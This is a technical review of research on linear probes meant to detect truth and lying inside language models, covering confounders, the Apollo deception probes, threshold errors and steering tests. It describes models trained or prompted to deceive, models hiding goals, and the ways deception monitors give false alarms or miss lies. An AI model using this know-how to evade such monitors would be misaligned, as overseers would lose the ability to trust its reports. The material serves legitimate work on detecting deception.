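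It is also unclear whether the probe's success is evidence of what the model believes. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt that survives in the residual stream. Recovering the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed Gemma's activations along the direction of the probe fitted on both speakers, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

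Given Jayabahu's result, a truth AUROC below 0.5 does not prove that the truth is gone. The result doesn't establish that aliasing caused any particular failure elsewhere. Jayabahu cites two other 2026 studies with below-chance results, an average of 0.376 after reinforcement learning and 0.374 under prompted deception, and leaves their cause open.

### A bit that the model has to infer

To test whether a probe could recover more than a copied input, Jayabahu removed the bit's value from the prompt. In one version, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the model has to work out that the bit is 0. Some trials use "more than" instead of "fewer than", so the model needs both the rule and which queue is longer to work out the bit.

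In a version of Gemma instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on both speakers stayed near chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, the corresponding probe reached 1.000 by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the bit in the intervening layers. Separate support comes from layers 8 and 16, where other probes could read both the order of the queues and the rule perfectly but a truth probe could not read the bit. If the truth probe had been doing the comparison itself, it should have succeeded at those layers too.

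This is better evidence of an inferred fact than the original game provides, but the model lied much less consistently. In one run, it deceived rivals on 54.5% of trials and answered allies correctly on only 73.3%. Rewards failed in all three attempts to train a model to infer the bit and then lie only to rivals. So the most striking result, a near-zero reading from a model that always deceives rivals, still comes only from tasks where the model is told the bit.

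The inferred task also shows how a narrow training set can produce a confounder. Jayabahu fitted another probe using only trials with the "more than" rule, where the bit is whether the first quantity is larger. It scored 1.000 on new trials of the same kind from layer 8 onwards. On trials with the opposite rule, its AUROC was 0.000 at layers 16 and 20. The probe had learned which quantity was larger, and testing it only on the "more than" rule would not have revealed this.

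### Varying the training examples

The obvious remedy for the negation failure is to train the probe on negated sentences too, and there is evidence that this works better than Levinstein and Herrmann's results suggest. As Jayabahu recounts, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found in 2024 that a direction learned from affirmative sentences mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Adding negated sentences to the training set separates the two directions.

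Phrasing should vary in other ways too. Azaria and Mitchell built most of their sentences from tables, and their probe did worse on 245 sentences written by the model OPT-6.7B. It classified about 70% of them as true, although only 48.6% were. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that it classifies anything plausible as true. Unusual words can instead lower a true sentence's score. The probe gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99 but "Kevin Durant is basketeer" only 0.05, although Azaria and Mitchell count both as true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested this type of probe on altered versions of statements and concludes that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

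The text before a training statement also affects what a probe learns to detect. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models school science questions with proposed answers, and put relevant facts, unrelated facts or random characters before the answer. Random characters don't affect whether an answer is correct, yet they shifted the reading of a linear probe on Llama 2 7B about as much as relevant facts did when the probe was fitted without any preceding facts. Fitting it with relevant facts present cut the ratio of the shift from random characters to the shift from relevant facts from 1.04 to 0.52. Accuracy rose only from 93% to 96%, so accuracy alone would have given little sign of the problem. Part of the drop in the ratio probably came from a stronger response to relevant facts rather than a weaker response to random characters.

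Jayabahu's changing letter codes are an easy precaution against confusing truth with the answer format. If "yes" always means true, a truth probe might just be reading the word the model is about to output. With random codes, the letter and the bit vary independently. In a version of Mistral-7B, separate probes could then read the letter with an AUROC of 0.975 and the bit with an AUROC of 1.000.

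Instructions need several wordings for much the same reason. Jayabahu fitted probes to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones. Four of the five pairs of instructions contrasted words such as "truth" and "falsehood", while the fifth avoided such cues. A probe fitted on those four pairs scored 0.404 on the fifth at layer 8, but 0.991 at layer 24. The early-layer probe had probably learned the cue words. Even at layer 24, recognising a deceptive instruction is different from recognising a lie, because the model may not follow the instruction.

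### Freezing one probe across conditions

Researchers often want to know whether a new prompt or further training has changed how a model represents truth. If they fit a new probe for each condition, a difference in the results may come from the probes rather than the model. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 system prompts about rivals, ranging from a hint to consider whether revealing the value was wise to an order to lie on every request, and kept the model's weights the same. One prompt served as the reference, and the other 14 were the test conditions.

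When probes were fitted on ally trials separately for each condition, their AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on ally trials under the reference prompt and then kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The gap was largest under one prompt, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation would not have distinguished them. The amount of lying didn't explain the low score, because under another prompt the model deceived rivals at nearly the same rate, about 80%, and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

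Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on both speakers in the stated-bit game to the inferred-bit task, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The bit was still readable in the new task, but not along the original direction. It is therefore best to report both results. If the frozen probe works and the refitted one fails, the problem is more likely to be the new fit. If only the refitted probe works, the information is present but the original probe can't be relied on to find it.

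Choosing the layer requires the same discipline. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* picks the best layer using the original statements, then uses the same layer for the altered ones.

### Splitting behaviour by the true answer

A model's overall rate of lying can also mislead. One reward-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B told every rival that the bit was 1, whatever the truth. Its answers to rivals were therefore false on 46.5% of trials, the ones where the bit was 0. Someone who saw only that rate might think the model had half learned to deceive. Its ally-fitted probe scored 0.815, which they might then take as evidence that a truth probe still works when a model lies occasionally.

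Researchers should also check separately how often the model is honest. An instructed version of Mistral-7B deceived rivals on every trial but told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so its ally-fitted probe's score of 0.970 is not a counterexample to the pattern in Gemma. In all of Jayabahu's recorded runs where the model told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and deceived rivals at least 99% of the time, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 or lower at the final layer.

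## Checking whether a lie detector responds to lying or to the topic of deception

Researchers need examples of lies to fit a lie detector, but language models rarely lie unless the prompt leads them to. Most training sets therefore pair lies told under instructions to lie with honest answers given under instructions to be honest. A probe can distinguish the two by detecting the instruction, the role it sets up or the topic of deception, and still be unable to recognise a lie.

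### Training the Apollo probe

The best-known detector of this type was published in 2025 by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They train it by entering a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's own reply under two instructions. One instruction is to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other is to pretend to be a dishonest person doing the same. They drop the last five tokens of the statement, so the text stops before it becomes true or false. They record the activations at each remaining token and fit a linear probe to predict which instruction the model received. To score a new reply, they average the probe's readings over its tokens.

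The training set contains no lies. The replies are the same in both classes, and the labels depend only on the instruction. The dishonest instruction is meant to create an intention to deceive, which the probe is meant to learn to detect. But the classes also differ in other ways. The word "dishonest" appears in only one prompt, and attention can carry information about it to every later token. A reply heading towards a true statement is also less likely after the dishonest instruction than after the honest one, because completing it would disobey the dishonest instruction. Cutting off the last five tokens weakens these differences but may not remove them.

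For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. With the default instructions, the probe's AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions from MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict facts they know. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the MASK figure to 0.697, although the researchers found them by trying many instructions on that same test.

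Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive, but their results are equally consistent with probes that detect a type of instruction. Jayabahu separated the two explanations by looking only at trials with a deceptive instruction, which the model sometimes obeyed. A probe fitted to detect the instruction distinguished the trials where the model obeyed from those where it did not with an AUROC of 0.721 to 0.840 at best. On new wordings and new rounds of the game, the range was 0.365 to 0.705.

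### The corrected catch rate

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores each reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of honest replies exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the honest replies and set the threshold at the value that 1% of those token scores exceeded.

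The two thresholds can be far apart because long replies contribute more tokens. Suppose 98 honest replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two more have a single token that scores 5. A threshold just above 0 looks very strict because it flags only 2 of the 19,602 tokens, but it flags 2 of the 100 replies, twice the intended rate.

Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate on a set of role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, giving a false-alarm rate above 1%. The correction did not change how the probe ranked replies, so its AUROC stayed the same.

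Both catch rates also depend on which honest replies are used to set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues used replies to everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. These requests rarely involve deception, so a 1% false alarm rate on them is weak evidence of how often the probe would flag an honest reply in a conversation about lying.

### Sarcasm, fiction and confessions

The false alarm rate can be very high on replies that are false but deceive nobody. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two Apollo probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One was the instruction probe described above. The other was a role-play probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had fitted on scenes in which a character has a reason either to be truthful or to deceive. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of replies when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's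 line. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of replies and the instruction probe flagged only 4%.

Deceptive words alone don't seem to trigger these probes. In the recital test, an actor playing a student gives a teacher a made-up excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In the translation test, the model translates a similar deceptive line into Spanish, and both probes flagged fewer than 36% of these replies. So speaking the line in character may matter more than its content. Or the translations may have scored lower because the model added honest comments about them, which would lower a score averaged over tokens.

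Whether all of these alarms are false depends on the definition of a lie. Gupta and colleagues label every reply in these tests honest because the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues define lies by the assistant's default belief, so they would count false claims the model makes while playing a medieval peasant as lies. The role-play probe's 96% would then be a nearly perfect detection rate.

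Lie detectors can also mistake fiction for lying. Natarajan and colleagues recount a 2024 finding that probes trained on honest and untruthful instructions caught most lies but also flagged much that wasn't a lie. The probes seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

A confession is an honest statement about deception, so it is a good test of whether a detector responds to lying or to the topic. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) includes confessions in its training data. In most of its 163,016 conversations, the assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. Only the last reply determines the label. If the first answer was a lie, admitting it is labelled honest and denying it dishonest. A probe that only detects whether a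 conversation contains a lie will get many of these labels wrong.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then compared two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one of them is lying. A probe distinguished the lying model's denials from the truthful model's with an AUROC of 0.995. The conversations had the same structure and subject, so this is strong evidence that the probe wasn't just detecting the topic. But the models had different training, so the probe might be detecting some other effect of the training that gave one of them the goal. The probe was also a small transformer that takes input from many tokens and several layers, so better training data may not fully explain its performance.

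### True and false answers under one prompt

If lies and honest answers share a prompt, a probe can't use the prompt to tell them apart. Von Klinski and colleagues ran this control with Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs. Of the 15 characters, five exist in the real world, such as an astrologer, five come from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a phrenologist. One of the researchers reviewed all 8,916 responses by hand.

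They used these responses to test eight earlier linear probes, one of them in two versions:

- **Apollo probes.** Besides the instruction and role-play probes, there is one made from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered "Yes" and "No".
- **Zou.** This is the forerunner of the Apollo instruction probe, by Andy Zou and colleagues, and uses almost the same pair of instructions.
- **Did-You-Lie.** Cooney and colleagues' probe asks the model whether its last reply was a lie and reads the activations at the "yes" or "no". In training, some lies are followed by a confession and others by a denial, so "no" does not always go with honesty.
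- **DolusChat.** Its training data pair a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt.
- **Helpful AI.** This probe is the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?"
- **Facts.** Its training data are true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, including negated ones. A second version presents the statements as replies in a chat.

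Von Klinski and colleagues first scored each answer under the prompt that produced it. On Llama, most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the prompt alone is enough to identify the label, because every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a character's. They then scored both answers under the character's prompt, so that the same conspiracy theorist appears to say once that the Moon landing was real and once that it was faked. The AUROC of Did-You-Lie fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and that of the Apollo instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. DolusChat's hardly changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

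Inserting a reply does not by itself ruin these probes. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this because the model would not normally give the true answer while playing the character, so the inserted text could have caused the drop. They put both answers under the assistant's prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one, and Did-You-Lie scored 0.991 and the Apollo instruction probe 0.819. The scores drop when the true answer is the one that doesn't fit the prompt.

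A more charitable interpretation of Did-You-Lie's reversal is that the probe detects lies relative to the character's beliefs. When a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is round, it may well represent that as a lie told by the flat-earther. Under the character's prompt, every answer agrees with either the assistant or the character, so defining the labels by the character's beliefs would reverse them all. The AUROC would rise from 0.328 to 0.672, and on Gemma 4 from 0.171 to 0.829. But this can't fully explain the results, because the same probe separated the answers on Gemma 4 perfectly when each stayed under its own prompt. There it ranked the flat-earther's in-character claims as less honest than the assistant's true ones, although both agree with what the speaker is supposed to believe.

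Another way to hold the prompt fixed is to have a model answer it many times. In the post *Caught and Corrected*, Glover, the founder of an AI company, gave four models 48 scenarios in which they had something to hide, such as a product defect, without telling them to lie. A linear probe separated deceptive from honest answers to the same scenario with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. A probe that read only the end of the prompt performed near chance. This is evidence that a probe can detect deception that nobody requested. However, the deceptive answers mostly withheld a fact, and the probe's direction was nearly the same as one fitted to concealment alone, so the probe may be detecting evasion rather than false statements.

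### Testing for obedience, likelihood and played belief

Under the character's prompt, a true answer disobeys the instruction to play the part, is less likely than the false answer and contradicts the character's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for these possible confounders with three more datasets. In each dataset, the confounder points away from the truth, so a probe that tracks it should score below 0.5.

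For likelihood, the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, the wrong answer to the next question is always the more likely one. For played belief, the prompt casts the model as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. For obedience, the prompt might require an answer in square brackets. The two candidate answers to 7 + 6 are then "(13)", which is true but disobedient, and "[11]", which is false but obedient. Other prompts require round brackets, so the shape of the brackets alone doesn't show whether an answer is obedient.

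The table gives the AUROCs for Llama. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe.

| Probe | Own prompts | Character's prompt | Likelihood | Played belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Apollo, one question | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Zou | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
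| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts, in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts with forced opposites | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on obedience. DolusChat scored 0.032, so it almost always rated the wrong sum in the right brackets as the more honest answer. The exception, Apollo's one-question probe, is no better as a lie detector, since it scored 0.196 on the answers under their own prompts and 0.000 on played belief. Results were more mixed in the Gemma models, where DolusChat scored 0.989 on obedience in Gemma 3 and Did-You-Lie scored 0.990 in Gemma 4.

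The table only partly supports obedience as the explanation for why probes fail on the characters. DolusChat did worst of all on obedience but best of the earlier probes under the character's prompt. Conversely, Did-You-Lie passed all three confounder tests on Gemma 4 with scores of at least 0.990, but scored 0.171 under the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounders remain to be found. Another possibility is that obeying a rule about brackets is too different from obeying an instruction to play a flat-earther for a probe's results on one to predict its results on the other.

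The DolusChat probe was the only earlier probe to score at least 0.9 under the character's prompt on all three models. Its training may explain this. The truthful and dishonest replies in its training data share a prompt, so it could not learn to rely on differences between prompts.

### Adding true answers that disobey

Von Klinski and colleagues build their own probe from the chat version of the facts probe by adding a third kind of training example, forced-opposite questions. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled a lie. The true answer disobeys the system prompt and is also very unlikely, because the model gives the obedient false answer more than 99% of the probability shared between the two.

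This probe scored 0.976 under the character's prompt and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores are not surprising, because they built the training data to break the link between truth and these confounders. The result on the characters is better evidence, since the training data contain no role-play. But obedience and likelihood also point away from the truth under the character's prompt, so the test partly measures resistance to confounders the researchers already knew about.

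Forced-opposite questions also account for only part of the improvement. The largest gain under the character's prompt came from changing which token the plain facts probe reads. Its score rose from 0.607 to 0.898 when it read the marker that ends the model's turn instead of the last token of the statement. Switching to a chat format made little difference to that score. Adding the forced-opposite questions then raised it from 0.885 to 0.975, even without the extra topic of chemical elements. The same addition accounted for most of the gain in obedience, raising that score from 0.105 to 1.000.

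The finished probe did worst on fictional characters, and its score for a Harry Potter wizard fell to 0.693 on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world.

### Honest mistakes

None of these results shows whether the probe tracks what the model believes or what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so its default belief always matches the facts. Testing the probe on honest mistakes would distinguish the two possibilities, since a detector of factual errors should flag them and a lie detector should not.

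Gupta and colleagues recommend testing deception probes on hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up without intending to deceive, but their own tests don't include any. Nobody seems to have published a false alarm rate for honest mistakes. False alarms seem likely because a probe can recover the right value when a model gives a wrong one, as *Attention Deficits in Language Models* reports.

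The closest thing to such a test is *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which had nine models carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. An AI judge compared each model's report with the record of what it had seen and done. A model that failed a task counted as honest if it said so. A linear probe for explicit false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with such claims and 295 without. But when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe detected only 18.9% of the runs with false claims. It detected 56.8% at a false-alarm rate of 2% and all of them at 5%.

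A model that admits a failure is saying something true, so this is not quite a test of honest mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also probed GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that Gemini models had written. The probe might detect GLM's representation of a mismatch between the report and the record, but it cannot show what Gemini believed when it wrote the report.

### When a correlate of lying is enough

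A detector that responds to something correlated with lying can still be useful. Cooney and colleagues argue this for audits, in which investigators use several tools to look for unwanted goals. Audits aim to prevent harmful behaviour, so a probe that detects misbehaviour in general may help regardless of what the model believes. A moderately good signal is enough for this purpose, but not enough to support a claim such as "this model almost certainly doesn't believe that it has a hidden goal".

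This seems right only as long as the correlation holds where people use the detector. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to choose a probe for the type of deception that worries them most, which is sensible if they can name the type in advance. Training on a more varied set of instructions does not always improve a probe. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo probes on Natarajan and colleagues' instructions and tested them on prompted lies, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The original Apollo probe also fell to 0.52 on models trained to hide a behaviour.

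Some correlates of lying are safer for a lie detector to track than others. A probe that flags the topic of deception could give useful warnings about a bookkeeping assistant, because the topic seldom comes up in its work. On a fiction-writing service, the same probe would give reviewers too many false alarms. Tracking obedience is more dangerous. If a company instructs its sales assistant to hide a product's defect, a probe that classifies obedient replies as honest will tend to miss the lies that the company ordered.

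## Changing the activations to see whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass every test for confounders and still read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. To check, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction while the model is running and see whether its answers change. They either steer, by pushing the activations along that direction, or ablate, by removing their component along it.

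### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector w to the activation vector h:

h' = h + αw.

The number α sets the size of the push, which is towards "true" if α is positive and towards "false" if it is negative. After the push, w·h' = w·h + α|w|², where |w| is the length of w. The probe's score therefore changes by α|w|² whatever the model does, so only a change in the model's behaviour is evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

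Ablation uses the unit vector u = w/|w|, which points the same way as w and has length 1:

h' = h − (u·h)u.

Here u·h is how far h extends along u. Because u·u = 1, the new value u·h' is zero for every input. True and false statements then get the same score, and a model that relied on this direction alone could no longer tell them apart.

In the toy model from earlier, h = (a, b), and the model's answer depends only on the sign of b. The table starts from the true statement with h = (1, 1), which all three probes score +1.

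| Change | New activations | Probe's new score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3·(0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | Flips to "false" |
| Subtract 3·(1, 0) | (−2, 1) | −2 | Stays "true" |
| Subtract 3·(0, 1) | (1, −2) | −2 | Flips to "false" |
| Ablate (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | Stays "true" |

Steering along (1, 0) doesn't change the answer, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use what that probe reads. But steering along (0.5, 0.5) can flip the answer, even though half of that probe's weight is on a, because the push also changes b. The size of the push matters too. Subtracting 1·(0.5, 0.5) leaves b at 0.5, so the answer stays the same, and a researcher who tried only that size would wrongly conclude that the direction has no effect.

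### Amnesic probing and truth directions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made ablation a standard test of probes in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and measured how well it still predicted words. A property can lie along several directions, so they removed one direction, fitted a new probe and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on the property.

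In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) shifted the activations of Llama 2 models along truth directions. They fitted the directions on statements about cities and applied them while the models judged statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. In the 13B model, the size of the effect depended on how they computed the direction from the same training statements. The weights of a logistic-regression probe scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for turning true into false. The mean difference, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, scored 0.77 and 0.90.

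Even a strong effect didn't show that a direction was specific to truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed the mean difference in activations between texts with likely and unlikely endings. This direction had nothing to do with truth, but it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

A probe can classify well and still give a poor direction for steering. Suppose that in the toy model b is now +1 or −1 plus random noise, and a is the same noise alone. The probe b − a cancels the noise and classifies every statement correctly, whereas b alone makes mistakes when the noise is large. But the model still answers from b. Pushing the activations a distance of 1 along the probe's direction, (−1, 1), changes b by only about 0.71, because part of the push goes into a. Pushing them the same distance along the mean difference, which here points along b, changes b by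 1.

To see how much this matters in practice, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a family of directions in three models from different developers:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how the activations vary among statements of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula corrects heavily for that variation, as the probe b − a does, while a very large λ leaves just the mean difference.

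The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But steering along the best truth probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference did. For positive sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference. If steering along an excellent truth probe has little effect, the reason may be that the direction is poor for steering, not that the model ignores the truth.

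### Controls

A large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will change a model's answers, so researchers compare the probe's direction with random directions of the same length. This control is necessary but easy to pass. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) found that the outputs of four models were sensitive to changes in effectively only about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the total. Most random directions largely miss these, so a direction that has nothing to do with truth can still beat a random one if it affects the output in some other way.

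It is fairer to compare directions that disturb the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker measure the disturbance on neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

K = the average of KL(p_0 ‖ p_T).

Here p_0 and p_T are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the push, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two are identical. They compare the effects of all directions at the same K, which also checks for side effects on text unrelated to the task. They acknowledge that two pushes with the same K may still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

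The output also has to stay coherent. If a steered model writes gibberish, its wrong answers aren't evidence about how it represents truth. As with probes, the final test has to use held-out data. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a small module trained to push a model towards correct answers earned a higher reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random push of the same size. The training reward alone would have suggested that the module worked, although 12 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

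### Splitting a truth probe into features

If changing the activations along a whole direction flips the model's answer, we still don't know which part of the direction caused the flip. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues addressed this in *Decodability is Not Causality* by splitting a truth probe into smaller pieces. They used Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's general truth direction, fitted on Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements as "True" or "False", and the probe still distinguished true statements from false with an AUROC of 0.98.

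They made the split with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, or features. It approximates each vector as

h ≈ f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + … + f_kd_k,

where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how active it is on this input. "Sparse" means that most of the f_i are zero for any one input. The dictionary here had 16,384 features. Multiplying both sides by the probe's weights gives

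w·h ≈ f_1(w·d_1) + f_2(w·d_2) + … + f_k(w·d_k),

so the size of w·d_i shows how strongly the probe's score depends on feature i when it is active.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by this number, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. They measured sensitivity as how fast the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" changes as f_i changes. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance alone would give about two.

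They then formed three equal groups of features: those near the top of both rankings, those near the top of the probe's ranking only, and random ones. To ablate a group, they subtracted f_id_i for each feature in it and let the model continue.

| Features removed | Answers flipped, main test | Answers flipped, held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% | 12.2% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% | 8.5% |
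| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

The range in the first row is for groups of 16 to 54 features. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips were not garbled output. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score nearly five times as much as removing the shared features did, which fits the claim that the probe reads a lot of information that the model hardly uses.

The shared features have an advantage because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their effect on the answer. But sensitivity alone doesn't explain the result, since removing the 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive flipped only about 5% of answers. The held-out data weaken the result more. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and measured flips on the other half, the shared features' lead over the probe-only ones shrank to less than four percentage points.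 The model may therefore still use features labelled "probe-only".

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects what the model says, but it is much less clear whether it does so as a belief. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but it also changed a larger share of its "True" answers (12%) than of its "False" ones (4%). The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, and the answers did not become more honest.

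If removing the features had made the model doubt that a statement was true, a model following the instruction to answer incorrectly should have become more willing to call the statement "True". The opposite happened, so the features look more like a push towards saying "True" than a belief that the statement is true. But the model was following the instruction poorly, so this is not a clean test. A better test would make the same change under an honest instruction and under a deceptive one that the model reliably obeys. The answers should move in opposite directions if the change affects the model's belief, and in the same direction if it affects the model's tendency to say "True".

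The method also depends on how much of the probe's score the autoencoder's features capture. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating in code, the features captured only 26%. Removing them hardly changed the reading on the original activations, so the experiment could not show which information that probe relied on.

### Steering an answer before the reasoning begins

Two other steering experiments seem to contradict each other about whether a probe's direction affects what a model does. The first, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), tested whether models settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. Five small models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The probe read the last token before the reasoning, and its direction was the difference between the mean activations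 when the model went on to answer "yes" and when it went on to answer "no". Its AUROC was above 0.9 for nearly every model on three of the four tasks, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning helped several of the models a lot.

They then steered towards the opposite answer at every token the model generated. According to the abstract of another version of the study, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, this flipped the answer in over 50% of cases. That figure alone is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, because a model too disrupted to reason would guess, and guessing changes about half of all answers to yes-or-no questions. The flip rate for random pushes of the same length levelled off at about 50%. Stronger evidence is that steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than random pushes in all cases, with the widest gaps in the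 two largest models.

Some of the steered reasoning supports the view that the direction carries meaning. One model's reasoning justified the new answer with the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other models' reasoning contained correct facts but reached the wrong conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that choosing a false fact that fits the new answer takes intact reasoning. But in a random sample of 200 steered responses, an AI judge found that 108 contained both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so many of the answers probably flipped simply because steering disrupted the reasoning.

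The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have made "yes" or "no" more likely at that point without changing an earlier decision. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, steering flipped hardly more answers than random pushes did, even on the task where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9.

### Steering a belief that a problem is solvable

In the second experiment, steering had no visible effect. In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) looked for a model's belief about whether it could solve a problem. They ran models on mathematics problems, labelled each by whether the model solved it, and selected 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems, matched for topic and length. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the label with 74.4% accuracy, and more powerful probes did no better.

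Adding the probe's weights to the activations at that token raised the probe's average estimate that hard mathematics problems were solvable from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model still solved 8.4% of them. Subtracting the weights on problems that the model could solve lowered the estimate from 0.94 to 0.05, while accuracy went from 91.3% to 91.2%. The results were the same for logic puzzles, coding and planning. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the model's belief is a "passive observer" of its reasoning.

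The jump from 0.04 to 0.97 came from steering along the probe's own weights, w, and measuring the result with the same probe. Adding αw to the activations has to raise that probe's score by α|w|², even if the probe reads only a correlate that the model doesn't use. The jump is therefore not evidence that the steering changed a belief.

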